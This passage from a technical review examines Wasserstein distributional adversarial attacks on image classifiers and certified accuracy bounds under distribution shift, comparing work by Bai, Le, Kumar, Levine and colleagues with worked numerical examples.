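With $C=0.2$, $W=2.2$ and $\delta\Upsilon=0.1$, for example, accuracy can fall by about 5 points at most.

This bound is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as the radius approaches zero but guarantees nothing at any particular radius. It also relies on the demanding assumption that the attack leaves the distributions of correctly classified and misclassified images almost unchanged, which Bai and colleagues interpret to mean that a small attack can rarely succeed. An efficient attacker instead pushes many images just across the boundary. Their losses are often well below $W$, so each error adds less loss than the formula assumes.

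In the experiments, the lower bound worked reasonably well for small per-image changes. Under a per-image attack with a radius of 4/255, the Rebuffi2021Fixing network kept 89.7 per cent of its original accuracy, and the bound was 86.9 per cent. The bound was looser at order 2. With a radius of 1/255, the same network kept 96.6 per cent under attack, compared with a bound of 86.0 per cent. At the standard per-image radius of 8/255, the bound was above the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, so it was wrong there and cannot serve as a certificate. It is still useful as a quick estimate, since it takes about 1.5 seconds per 100 images on the largest networks, where AutoAttack needs almost 40 minutes.

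### Training for order 2

Bai and colleagues proposed two training methods in 2023 but did not test them. One adds $\delta\Upsilon$ to the training loss, and the other trains on images that the distributional attack has altered. The shared budget makes both difficult in practice, because $\Upsilon$ depends on the gradients of the whole training set, while ordinary training updates the network after each small batch. Bai and colleagues suggested computing $\Upsilon$ once per pass through the data and using that value throughout the next pass.

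The same researchers turned to fine-tuning in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025). Their method extends TRADES, a per-image training method that minimizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the original images. The second penalizes changes in the network's output on nearby images, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The extension gives the attacker one budget for the whole distribution instead of a cap on each image, and uses sensitivity analysis to approximate the worst case.

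The method's additional training made a range of pretrained RobustBench networks more robust to distributional attacks, while their per-image robustness stayed at about its original level. This suggests that a network can gain distributional robustness without losing per-image robustness. But the evidence is experimental, and a stronger attack could show that the networks are less robust than measured.

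### Choosing how much of each image to move

A stronger distributional attack probably exists. The gradient attack moves images with a steep loss the most, whereas the greedy plan moves each image just far enough to cross the decision boundary. Shrinking all the perturbations by a common factor can also move an image that has barely crossed the boundary back to the correct side.

In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) propose a Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) that finds misclassified pictures and divides the budget in separate stages. The first stage starts from each correctly classified image and selects the few wrong labels with the highest scores. For each of these labels, it takes up to 16 gradient steps that raise the wrong label's score relative to the correct one. When the predicted label changes, the search repeatedly halves the last step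 to locate the boundary more precisely. It keeps the closest misclassified picture found across these labels.

The second stage solves a linear programme to find how much of each image's probability to move to each candidate picture. When each image has one candidate and the attacker wants to maximize errors, the programme reduces to the greedy calculation. An earlier version of the method did this calculation directly, sorting the images by distance and altering the closest first.

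Le and colleagues tested 18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ground cost was $\ell_\infty$, with a radius of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the results for one ResNet-18 on each dataset. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that any method achieved at order 1.

| Dataset | No attack | Order infinity, AutoAttack | Order 2, gradient attack of Bai and colleagues | Order 2, WDA | Order 1, lowest |
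|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the earlier attack had overestimated accuracy at order 2 by at least 21 points. Much of the difference comes from better use of the budget. Le and colleagues kept the gradient attack as the source of candidates but also ran it at four times the radius, refined its results and chose the weights with the linear programme. These changes lowered accuracy from 46.71 to 31.42 per cent, and their own search lowered it by another 6 points. Across the ten CIFAR-10 networks, mean accuracy at order 2 was 29.5 per cent with their search and 33.6 per cent with candidates from the gradient attack. Their search was also faster, taking 21 minutes per network compared with 49.

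At order infinity there is no shared budget to divide, so the second stage offers almost no advantage. In this case, AutoAttack remained the strongest method on all three ResNet-18 networks.

The true worst-case accuracy may be even lower, because the search can miss misclassified images that are closer to the originals. The order-2 rankings from 2023 and the gains from fine-tuning need to be rechecked with the stronger attack.

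Le and colleagues also cite Partial Sinkhorn, a 2026 attack by Bertolace and colleagues for the order-1 ball. It adds an entropy term to the transport between datasets, so it belongs with Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimization, not with the projected Sinkhorn attack on pixels.

### A certificate that is exact only for unbounded inputs

An earlier version of the paper by Le and colleagues presented tight certificates alongside the attack. The current version has a new title, and neither the title nor the abstract mentions them. The certificates concern the average loss at order 1. For networks of rectified linear units, which are linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space, the result is

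$$\mathbb E_{P_N}[\ell]+\mathbf l\,\epsilon\ \le\ \sup_{P:\,W_1(P,P_N)\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{P_N}[\ell]+\mathbf L\,\epsilon .$$

$P_N$ is the test set. The loss can rise by at most $\mathbf L$ per unit of distance, where the value of $\mathbf L$ comes from the steepest linear region. The right-hand side is a certificate because, if the average movement is at most $\epsilon$, the average loss can rise by at most $\mathbf L\epsilon$.

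The constant $\mathbf l$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can keep rising along a straight line that never ends. To prove the left-hand inequality, Le and colleagues send a small part of one image's probability very far away. If the test set has $N$ images and the destination is at distance $D$, the attacker can afford to move a share $N\epsilon/D$ of that image. The loss at the destination is about $\mathbf lD$ higher, so the average rises by

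$$\frac1N\cdot\frac{N\epsilon}{D}\cdot\mathbf lD=\mathbf l\,\epsilon,$$

and the approximation improves as $D$ grows.

When the steepest direction stays inside one linear region forever, $\mathbf l=\mathbf L$ and the certificate is exact. But the proof of exactness uses inputs far outside the range from black to white. Valid images are at most 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, so for an attacker limited to them, the certificate is still an upper bound on the loss but may be loose.

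In the current version, Le and colleagues instead emphasize a problem with any use of average loss to compare classifiers. They prove that worst-case loss and robust accuracy always rank classifiers the same way only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition.

Minimizing the worst-case loss can select a classifier that is always wrong over one that is always right. Suppose a test set with ten possible labels contains only cats. The first classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.11 for every picture and each of the other nine labels about 0.099. It is always right, and no attack can change its output, but its loss is $-\log0.11\approx2.21$. The second gives "cat" 0.49 and "dog" 0.51 for every picture, so it is always wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. This example is contrived, but Le and colleagues found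 pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks whose order under attack also depended on whether they measured errors or cross-entropy. A certificate for the average loss is still a valid upper bound, but it doesn't show which of two networks will make fewer errors.

### Who could spend such a budget

Bai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and the data distribution perfectly, but they do not identify anyone who would face a shared budget. The attacker would not need to know every image in advance, because the greedy plan amounts to a threshold. In the order-1 example, the attacker alters every image closer than 0.8 and some of those at exactly 0.8. Someone who had seen enough earlier images to choose the threshold could apply it to new ones as they arrived. A person who controlled a camera, or the software that prepares images for a classifier, could do this.

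Limiting only the average movement is harder to justify, since some changes can then be easy to see. The search by Le and colleagues can change every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range.

The strongest attacks start with small changes, but the ball also allows much larger ones, including the outright replacement of a few images, as with the handwritten digits. With 10,000 images and a radius of 8/255, the attacker could replace nine of them with any pictures at order 2, and 313 at order 1. Each replacement keeps the old label, so a classifier that correctly recognises the new picture still counts as wrong.

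A limit on the average would make sense if the defender checked incoming data only in bulk, for example with an alarm that compares each day's images with a reference set. An attacker could then hide a few large changes among many untouched images. But the alarm would have to measure something close to the transport cost in the threat model, and the papers describe no such system.

Bai and colleagues justify the threat model more broadly, connecting it to performance on data outside the training sample and to Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that can't be assigned probabilities. In this view, the changes to the data represent ignorance about the true distribution, so they don't need to be hard to notice.

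The supporting theorem is too weak for images because it requires the sample to lie close to the true distribution. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so this would again take an impossible number of images. Bai and colleagues mention work by Rui Gao that avoids this dependence on dimension under additional conditions, but they do not apply it to their networks.

The shared budget is more convincing as a measurement than as a description of an attacker, because it exposes networks whose images are barely farther from the decision boundary than the standard radius. Per-image accuracies at many radii would provide the same information. They determine the share of images at each distance from the boundary, which is all the greedy calculation uses.

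## From certified images to certified accuracy on shifted data

Attacks on a whole test set show how far accuracy can fall, but a stronger attack may lower it further. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* gives a lower bound on accuracy that holds for every data distribution within a given order-1 Wasserstein distance of the original. The bound comes from randomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi had used to certify single images. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) is the final version of the same work, with experiments on a second dataset.

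### One noisy copy instead of a vote

Levine and Feizi classify thousands of noisy copies of an image and take a vote. Kumar and colleagues classify a single noisy copy and return the network's label for it, so a prediction takes no more computation than usual. Let $q(x,y)$ be the probability that this random procedure gives image $x$ its correct label $y$. The average of $q$ over the data is the expected accuracy.

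Their theorem limits how much this average can change. If $D$ is the original distribution and $\tilde D$ the shifted one, then

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{D}[q(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{\tilde D}[q(x,y)]\Big|\ \le\ \psi(\epsilon)\qquad\text{whenever } W_1(D,\tilde D)\le\epsilon .$$

The function $\psi$ depends only on the noise and must be increasing and concave. For two images at distance $d$, $\psi(d)$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between their noisy copies, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel and $\ell_2$ distances, $\psi(d)=\operatorname{erf}\big(d/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where erf is the error function. For small $d$ this is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$.

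The proof starts from a transport plan with average cost at most $\epsilon$. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the plan matches each image with one that has the same label. For two matched images at distance $d$, the probability of any event on the noisy copy differs by at most $\psi(d)$, and this includes the event that the network labels the copy correctly. Accuracy therefore changes by at most the average of $\psi(d)$ over the plan. Because $\psi$ is concave, Jensen's inequality shows that this average is at most $\psi$ of the average distance, which is at most $\psi(\epsilon)$.

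Concavity accounts for the budget being shared across images. Randomizing the input ensures that a small change to an image changes its chance of a correct label only slightly, so no image is a tiny change away from certain failure.

The method works with any network because the noise provides the smoothness that Sinha and colleagues had to require of the loss. However, the noise also lowers accuracy on unshifted images.

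### Colour, hue and brightness

The theorem works with any ground cost for which someone can find suitable noise. Kumar and colleagues use it to certify robustness to visible changes in photographs. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The cost of turning one image into another is the length of the shortest vector $\theta$ whose colour shift turns the first into the second, or infinity if there is no such vector.

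Two colour shifts in a row are equivalent to one shift with the sum of their parameters $\theta$. Adding random noise to $\theta$ therefore plays the same role as adding noise to pixels. The same method applies to hue shifts and to joint shifts in brightness and saturation.

| Change to CIFAR-10 photographs | Noise applied before classification | Largest possible loss of accuracy at shift $\epsilon$ |
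|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gaussian noise on the exponents, $\sigma=10$ | $\operatorname{erf}(\epsilon/28.3)$ |
| Colour | Keep one channel at random | none, certified accuracy 87.1% |
| Hue | Rotate all hues by a random angle | none, certified accuracy 87.9% |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform exponents between 0 and 12 | $\epsilon/12$ |

Doubling the red in every photograph is a shift of about 0.82, because the rescaling cancels any factor common to all three channels. With $\sigma=10$, this shift can lower accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. The same change is very large in $\ell_2$. On a uniformly grey image, it leaves red at 1 and halves the other two channels, which moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of 22.6.

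The two constant certificates hold at every radius because the noise erases the property that shifts. A random rotation of the hue produces the same distribution of hues whatever the original hue was, so $\psi$ is zero. This is closer to discarding the hue information than to tolerating an error in it. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=10$ nearly erases the shifted property too, since it typically multiplies the strongest channel by a factor a few hundred times larger than the next channel's, leaving little of the others.

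These balls are also much narrower than their radii suggest. Under the colour certificate, any change other than a pure colour shift has infinite transport cost, so the certificate does not cover a colour shift combined with a little sensor noise. For brightness and saturation, the proof that shifts add up covers only non-negative exponents.

Kumar and colleagues compared the certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of an unprotected network under random shifts of each type. The certified accuracy was often higher, so it guarantees more than the unprotected network achieved even without an adversary. A network trained on randomly shifted images roughly matched or exceeded the certified accuracy when the shifts were small. Training on such images evidently provides much of the practical benefit, and randomizing the input makes it possible to prove a guarantee.

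### Attackers and poisoned photographs

With $\ell_2$ distance as the ground cost and Gaussian noise on the pixels, the theorem covers adversarial attacks whose average size is at most $\epsilon$. At $\sigma=0.4$, an attack with an average size of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 9.9 points.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues attacked an unprotected network with a greedy strategy. They looked for the smallest change to each image that would fool the network, then changed only the images for which it was no larger than a threshold. The smoothed network's certified accuracy was well above the unprotected network's accuracy under this attack. The strategy appeared in the 2022 version of their paper, before the attack that Bai and colleagues believed to be the first for distributional threat models.

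The conference version adds an attacker who alters a difficult image with a probability chosen to keep the expected change within the budget.

The theorem limits the difference in accuracy in both directions, so Kumar and colleagues also use accuracy on altered data to bound accuracy on ordinary data. They apply this to "unlearnable" datasets, in which every photograph has been altered so that a classifier trained on them does well on other altered photographs but badly on ordinary ones. The publisher may want to protect privacy, or to sell a useless classifier that passes its validation test. If each photograph has changed by at most 0.1 in $\ell_2$, the accuracy of a classifier with noise of 0.4 can differ by at most 9.9 points between altered and ordinary photographs. A buyer can therefore measure accuracy on the altered photographs and subtract 9.9 points to get a lower bound for ordinary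 ones.

In the experiments, the two accuracies stayed close even under large alterations, but the noise substantially reduced both. The proof requires the publisher to alter each photograph independently, using a helper network fixed in advance. The original method optimizes all the alterations together, so Kumar and colleagues had to modify it for their guarantee to apply.

### Turning certified images into an accuracy floor

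Certificates for single images also imply a lower bound on accuracy on shifted data, whatever method produced them. Suppose a classifier labels a share $a$ of the data correctly and with a certificate of radius $r$. Let the data then shift by at most $\rho$ in order-1 Wasserstein distance, measured using the same distance between images as the certificates, with labels unchanged.

Some transport plan moves the images by at most $\rho$ on average. By Markov's inequality, the share that moves further than $r$ is at most $\rho/r$, since a larger share would by itself push the average above $\rho$. An image can end up misclassified only if it had no certificate or if it moved further than $r$. The first group has a share of $1-a$ and the second at most $\rho/r$, so

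$$\text{accuracy after the shift}\ \ge\ a-\frac{\rho}{r}.$$

For a ball of order $p$, the same argument gives a lower bound of $a-(\rho/r)^p$. If $\rho<r$, this bound approaches $a$ as $p$ grows. This is the expected limit, because at order infinity no image can leave its certified ball.

The flow-smoothed MNIST classifier of Levine and Feizi correctly classifies half of the test digits with a certified radius of at least 0.0132. If the test set shifts by an average of 0.00132 in pixel-transport distance, at most a tenth of the digits can have moved more than 0.0132, so accuracy is still at least 40 per cent. At an average shift of 0.0066, this lower bound falls to zero.

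The formula is the best possible if $a$ and $r$ are all one knows, but certification usually produces a separate radius $r_i$ for each of the $n$ images. The dual formula of Ho-Nguyen and Wright can use them all. For any $r>0$,

$$\text{accuracy after the shift}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\rho}{r}-\frac1n\sum_i\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{r_i}{r}\Big).$$

The resulting lower bound is never below $a-\rho/r$, because an image whose radius is slightly less than $r$ now counts as a small loss instead of a full one.

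The second formula gives a stronger guarantee in the earlier example of five images at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 from the decision boundary. If a perfect certificate certifies each image out to its full distance and the budget is 0.25, the simple formula's best guarantee is $0.4-0.3125$, or 8.75 per cent, at $r=0.8$. The second formula with the same $r$ guarantees 26.25 per cent, exactly the accuracy that the greedy attack leaves.

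### Why an accuracy floor does not certify an image

As with the bound on the average loss, the opponent can use the whole budget on one image. With 10,000 test digits and an average budget of 0.01 pixels of transport per image, the total budget is 100 pixels, while the longest distance within a 28 by 28 image is 38.2 pixels. The opponent can therefore turn any chosen digit into any other image with the same total brightness.

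A guarantee of 90 per cent accuracy allows any 1,000 of the 10,000 digits to be misclassified. Suppose 900 digits lie 0.0001 from the decision boundary and the other 9,100 lie at distance 1. Fooling the 900 uses 0.09 of the total budget of 100, and the remaining 99.91 is enough to fool 99 of the others. Accuracy stays above 90 per cent, so the guarantee is true, but an invisible change to any of the 900 is enough to fool the classifier.

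The guarantee does imply that at least 90 per cent of the digits are individually safe against changes smaller than 0.1, though it gives no way to identify them. If more than 10 per cent lay closer to the boundary than 0.1, the attacker could push more than 10 per cent across with an average budget of 0.01, which the guarantee rules out.

The one exception is a guarantee that rules out even one additional error. Suppose the classifier gets 9,800 of the 10,000 digits right, and its accuracy provably stays above 97.99 per cent over the whole ball. One more error would bring it down to 97.99 per cent, so using the full budget to perturb a single correctly classified digit cannot make the classifier get it wrong. Each of these digits is therefore certified at radius $10{,}000\,\rho$, or at $100\,\rho$ if the ball has order 2.

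Such guarantees are possible only for very small budgets. With $\rho=0.01$ the radius would be 100, so every correctly classified digit would have to keep its label when changed into any other picture. That is impossible for two digits with different labels. To certify each digit at 0.01, about the radius that smoothing achieves for half of them, $\rho$ would have to be one millionth. The accuracy bound would also have to be exact to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The floors of Kumar and colleagues are never that precise, because their allowance for sampling error alone exceeds that margin. If the ball is centered on a continuous population, a single image has no weight and the exception disappears.

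### Pixel transport inside data transport

The examples with digits use the nested distance, in which pixel transport between two images is the ground cost for comparing two datasets:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=W_1^{\text{pixels}}(x,x')+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\neq y'\}.$$

At order infinity, this is the threat model of Wong and colleagues applied to every image in a test set. At order 1, it limits only the average pixel-transport distance. If one digit in a hundred is shifted sideways by a pixel, the dataset moves by at most 0.01 at order 1 but can move by as much as 1 at order infinity.

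The order-1 ball contains every ball of higher order with the same radius and ground cost, so a floor proved for order 1 also holds for order infinity. In *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, the earlier version of their paper, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) point out that most certificates based on how fast the loss can change apply to the order-1 ball, while standard attacks explore only the order-infinity ball. An attack and a certificate can then seem far apart merely because they concern different balls.

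For the flow-smoothed digits, the certificates guarantee 50 per cent accuracy at order infinity and radius 0.0132. At order 1 and the same radius, the formula $a-\rho/r$ gives $0.5-1=-0.5$, a negative bound that guarantees nothing.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a second route to an order-1 floor, because flow noise satisfies its conditions with pixel transport as the ground cost. Shifting Laplace noise on one border by $s$ gives a total variation of $1-e^{-s/(\sqrt2\sigma)}$, and dividing the same $s$ among several borders cannot give more. Converting to straight-line distances, as Levine and Feizi do, multiplies the distance by $\sqrt2$. The result is

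$$\psi(\rho)=1-e^{-\rho/\sigma}.$$

Levine and Feizi report how often their network labels a single noisy digit correctly, which is the only other number the theorem needs. For an average shift of 0.00132, the two routes give these floors, before any allowance for sampling error:

| Flow noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on one noisy copy | Floor from the theorem | Floor from the median certified radius |
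|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.94% | 74.7% | 36.9% |
| 0.01 | 94.95% | 82.6% | 40.0% |
| 0.02 | 79.72% | 73.3% | 36.1% |

For the same trained network, the theorem guarantees about twice as much accuracy as the last column does. Part of the difference arises because the last column uses only the median radius, and using the full list of certified radii would raise its guarantee. The theorem also applies to a different classifier, one that predicts from a single noisy copy and may give a different prediction the next time. The last column applies to the majority vote, which also provides certificates for individual digits.

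### Changing the ground cost

A certificate stated in a distance $d_1$ can cover a shift measured in another distance $d_2$ if there is a constant $K$ such that $d_1(x,x')\le K\,d_2(x,x')$ for all the images concerned. The cost of any transport plan under $d_1$ is then at most $K$ times its cost under $d_2$. A shift of size $\rho$ under $d_2$ therefore has size at most $K\rho$ under $d_1$, and a certificate of radius $K\rho$ covers it.

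Pixel transport and $\ell_2$ are related in this way. Let $S$ be the sum of an image's pixel values before scaling. Moving an amount $m$ from one pixel to another changes the image by $\sqrt2\,m$ in $\ell_2$. Every such move covers at least one pixel, so the total amount moved is at most $S$ times the pixel-transport distance, and

$$\|x-x'\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt2\,S\,W_1^{\text{pixels}}(x,x').$$

This is the $\ell_2$ counterpart of Levine and Feizi's bound on the $\ell_1$ distance. An order-1 certificate with $\ell_2$ radius $R$ covers average pixel-transport shifts up to $R/(\sqrt2\,S)$. For a digit as bright as 100 white pixels, the limit is $0.0071R$. For the half-bright photograph, where $S$ is 1,536, it is only $0.00046R$. In the earlier example, an $\ell_2$ shift of 0.1 could lower accuracy by 9.9 points. For images as bright as the photograph, that shift covers pixel-transport shifts only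 up to 0.000046.

The conversion is valid but often loose. Shifting the earlier bar of 20 white pixels sideways by one pixel gives a pixel-transport distance of 1, for which the inequality allows an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 28.3. The actual $\ell_2$ distance is only 6.3, because the movement is spread over many pixels. If the bar shifts by ten pixels, the pixel-transport distance rises to 10, but the $\ell_2$ distance is still 6.3. For large shifts, it is better to measure the $\ell_2$ distance directly than to convert.

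The opposite conversion is useless in practice. For 28 by 28 images scaled to a total of 1, simple norm inequalities guarantee only that the pixel-transport distance is at most about 535 times the $\ell_2$ distance. The factor is this large because a little light from each of hundreds of pixels can move across the whole image. The bound also doesn't cover changes in total brightness, because pixel transport assigns them no finite distance.

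The order of the Wasserstein distance also needs converting. Sinha and colleagues measure their radius in squared units, so an order-1 certificate with $\ell_2$ radius 0.2 covers their ball of radius 0.04. For the reverse conversion, two digit images are at most 28 apart in $\ell_2$, so the squared distance is at most 28 times the distance. A certificate from Sinha and colleagues at radius 0.04 therefore covers order-1 shifts only up to 0.04/28, or about 0.0014.

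Combining these steps shows how much a mismatched ground cost can weaken a guarantee. Suppose an attacker keeps every digit within a pixel-transport distance of 0.0132, and each digit is as bright as 100 white pixels. The $\ell_2$ change is then at most 1.87, and its square is at most 3.5, the upper end of the range that Sinha and colleagues plotted. At 3.5, their bound on the loss is too high to guarantee that the network classifies even one digit correctly. Levine and Feizi's certificates, which use the right ground cost from the start, guarantee correct classification for half of the digits.

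### Brightness, channels and samples

The factor $S$ differs between images. Moving 1 per cent of the light by one pixel shifts half a white pixel's worth of light in a digit with total brightness 50, and three times as much in a digit with total brightness 150. Because the images share a budget, an attacker can concentrate it on the brightest digits, so a safe conversion has to use the largest $S$ in the dataset rather than the average.

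The inequality between the two distances also requires the image to have the same brightness before and after the change. Under the 2019 definition, a copy 30 times darker is at distance zero, but for an average digit the $\ell_2$ change is 8.9. The inequality fails completely in this case, so any certificate converted with it no longer holds.

In colour images, Levine and Feizi scale all three channels together and require each to keep its own share of the light. If channel $k$ holds a share $s_k$, the distance between two images is the weighted sum of the distances within the channels:

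$$W_1(x,x')=\sum_k s_k\,W_1\big(x^{(k)},x'^{(k)}\big).$$

Hu and colleagues leave out the weights. Suppose red holds 80 per cent of the light, green 15 and blue 5. Moving a tenth of the blue light by one pixel gives a distance of 0.005 with the weights and 0.1 without them. The same move in red gives 0.08 with the weights and 0.1 without them. The ratio between the two distances depends on the image and the channel, so no single factor converts the radius for a whole dataset.

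Pixel transport cannot produce colour shifts if light must stay in its channel, because colour shifts change how much of the light each channel holds. The only shift covered by both a colour certificate and a pixel-transport certificate is therefore the trivial one, which leaves the images unchanged.

Finally, a guarantee for shifts of a test set does not automatically cover shifts of the population it was drawn from. The 40 per cent floor for digits relies on half of 10,000 test images having certificates. With 99.9 per cent confidence, at least 48.5 per cent of images in the population would receive one. Each certificate also has a 5 per cent chance of error. Allowing for both sampling error and wrong certificates lowers the share to 45.7 per cent and the floor to about 36 per cent.

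Kumar and colleagues avoid the second correction because they do not certify individual images. They estimate accuracy under noise with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact confidence limit for a proportion, and subtract $\psi(\epsilon)$. This takes about 25 seconds for 100,000 samples. But the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so the samples presumably include several noisy copies of each. For a certified accuracy near 87 per cent, 100,000 independent images would justify a margin of 0.3 points, but 10,000 could require about 1 point.

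The estimated size of the shift must also account for sampling error. In the 2022 version, the distance plotted for the attack on the unprotected network was an average over the test images. The 2023 version adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, so that the plotted distance is an upper bound for the population with 99 per cent confidence.
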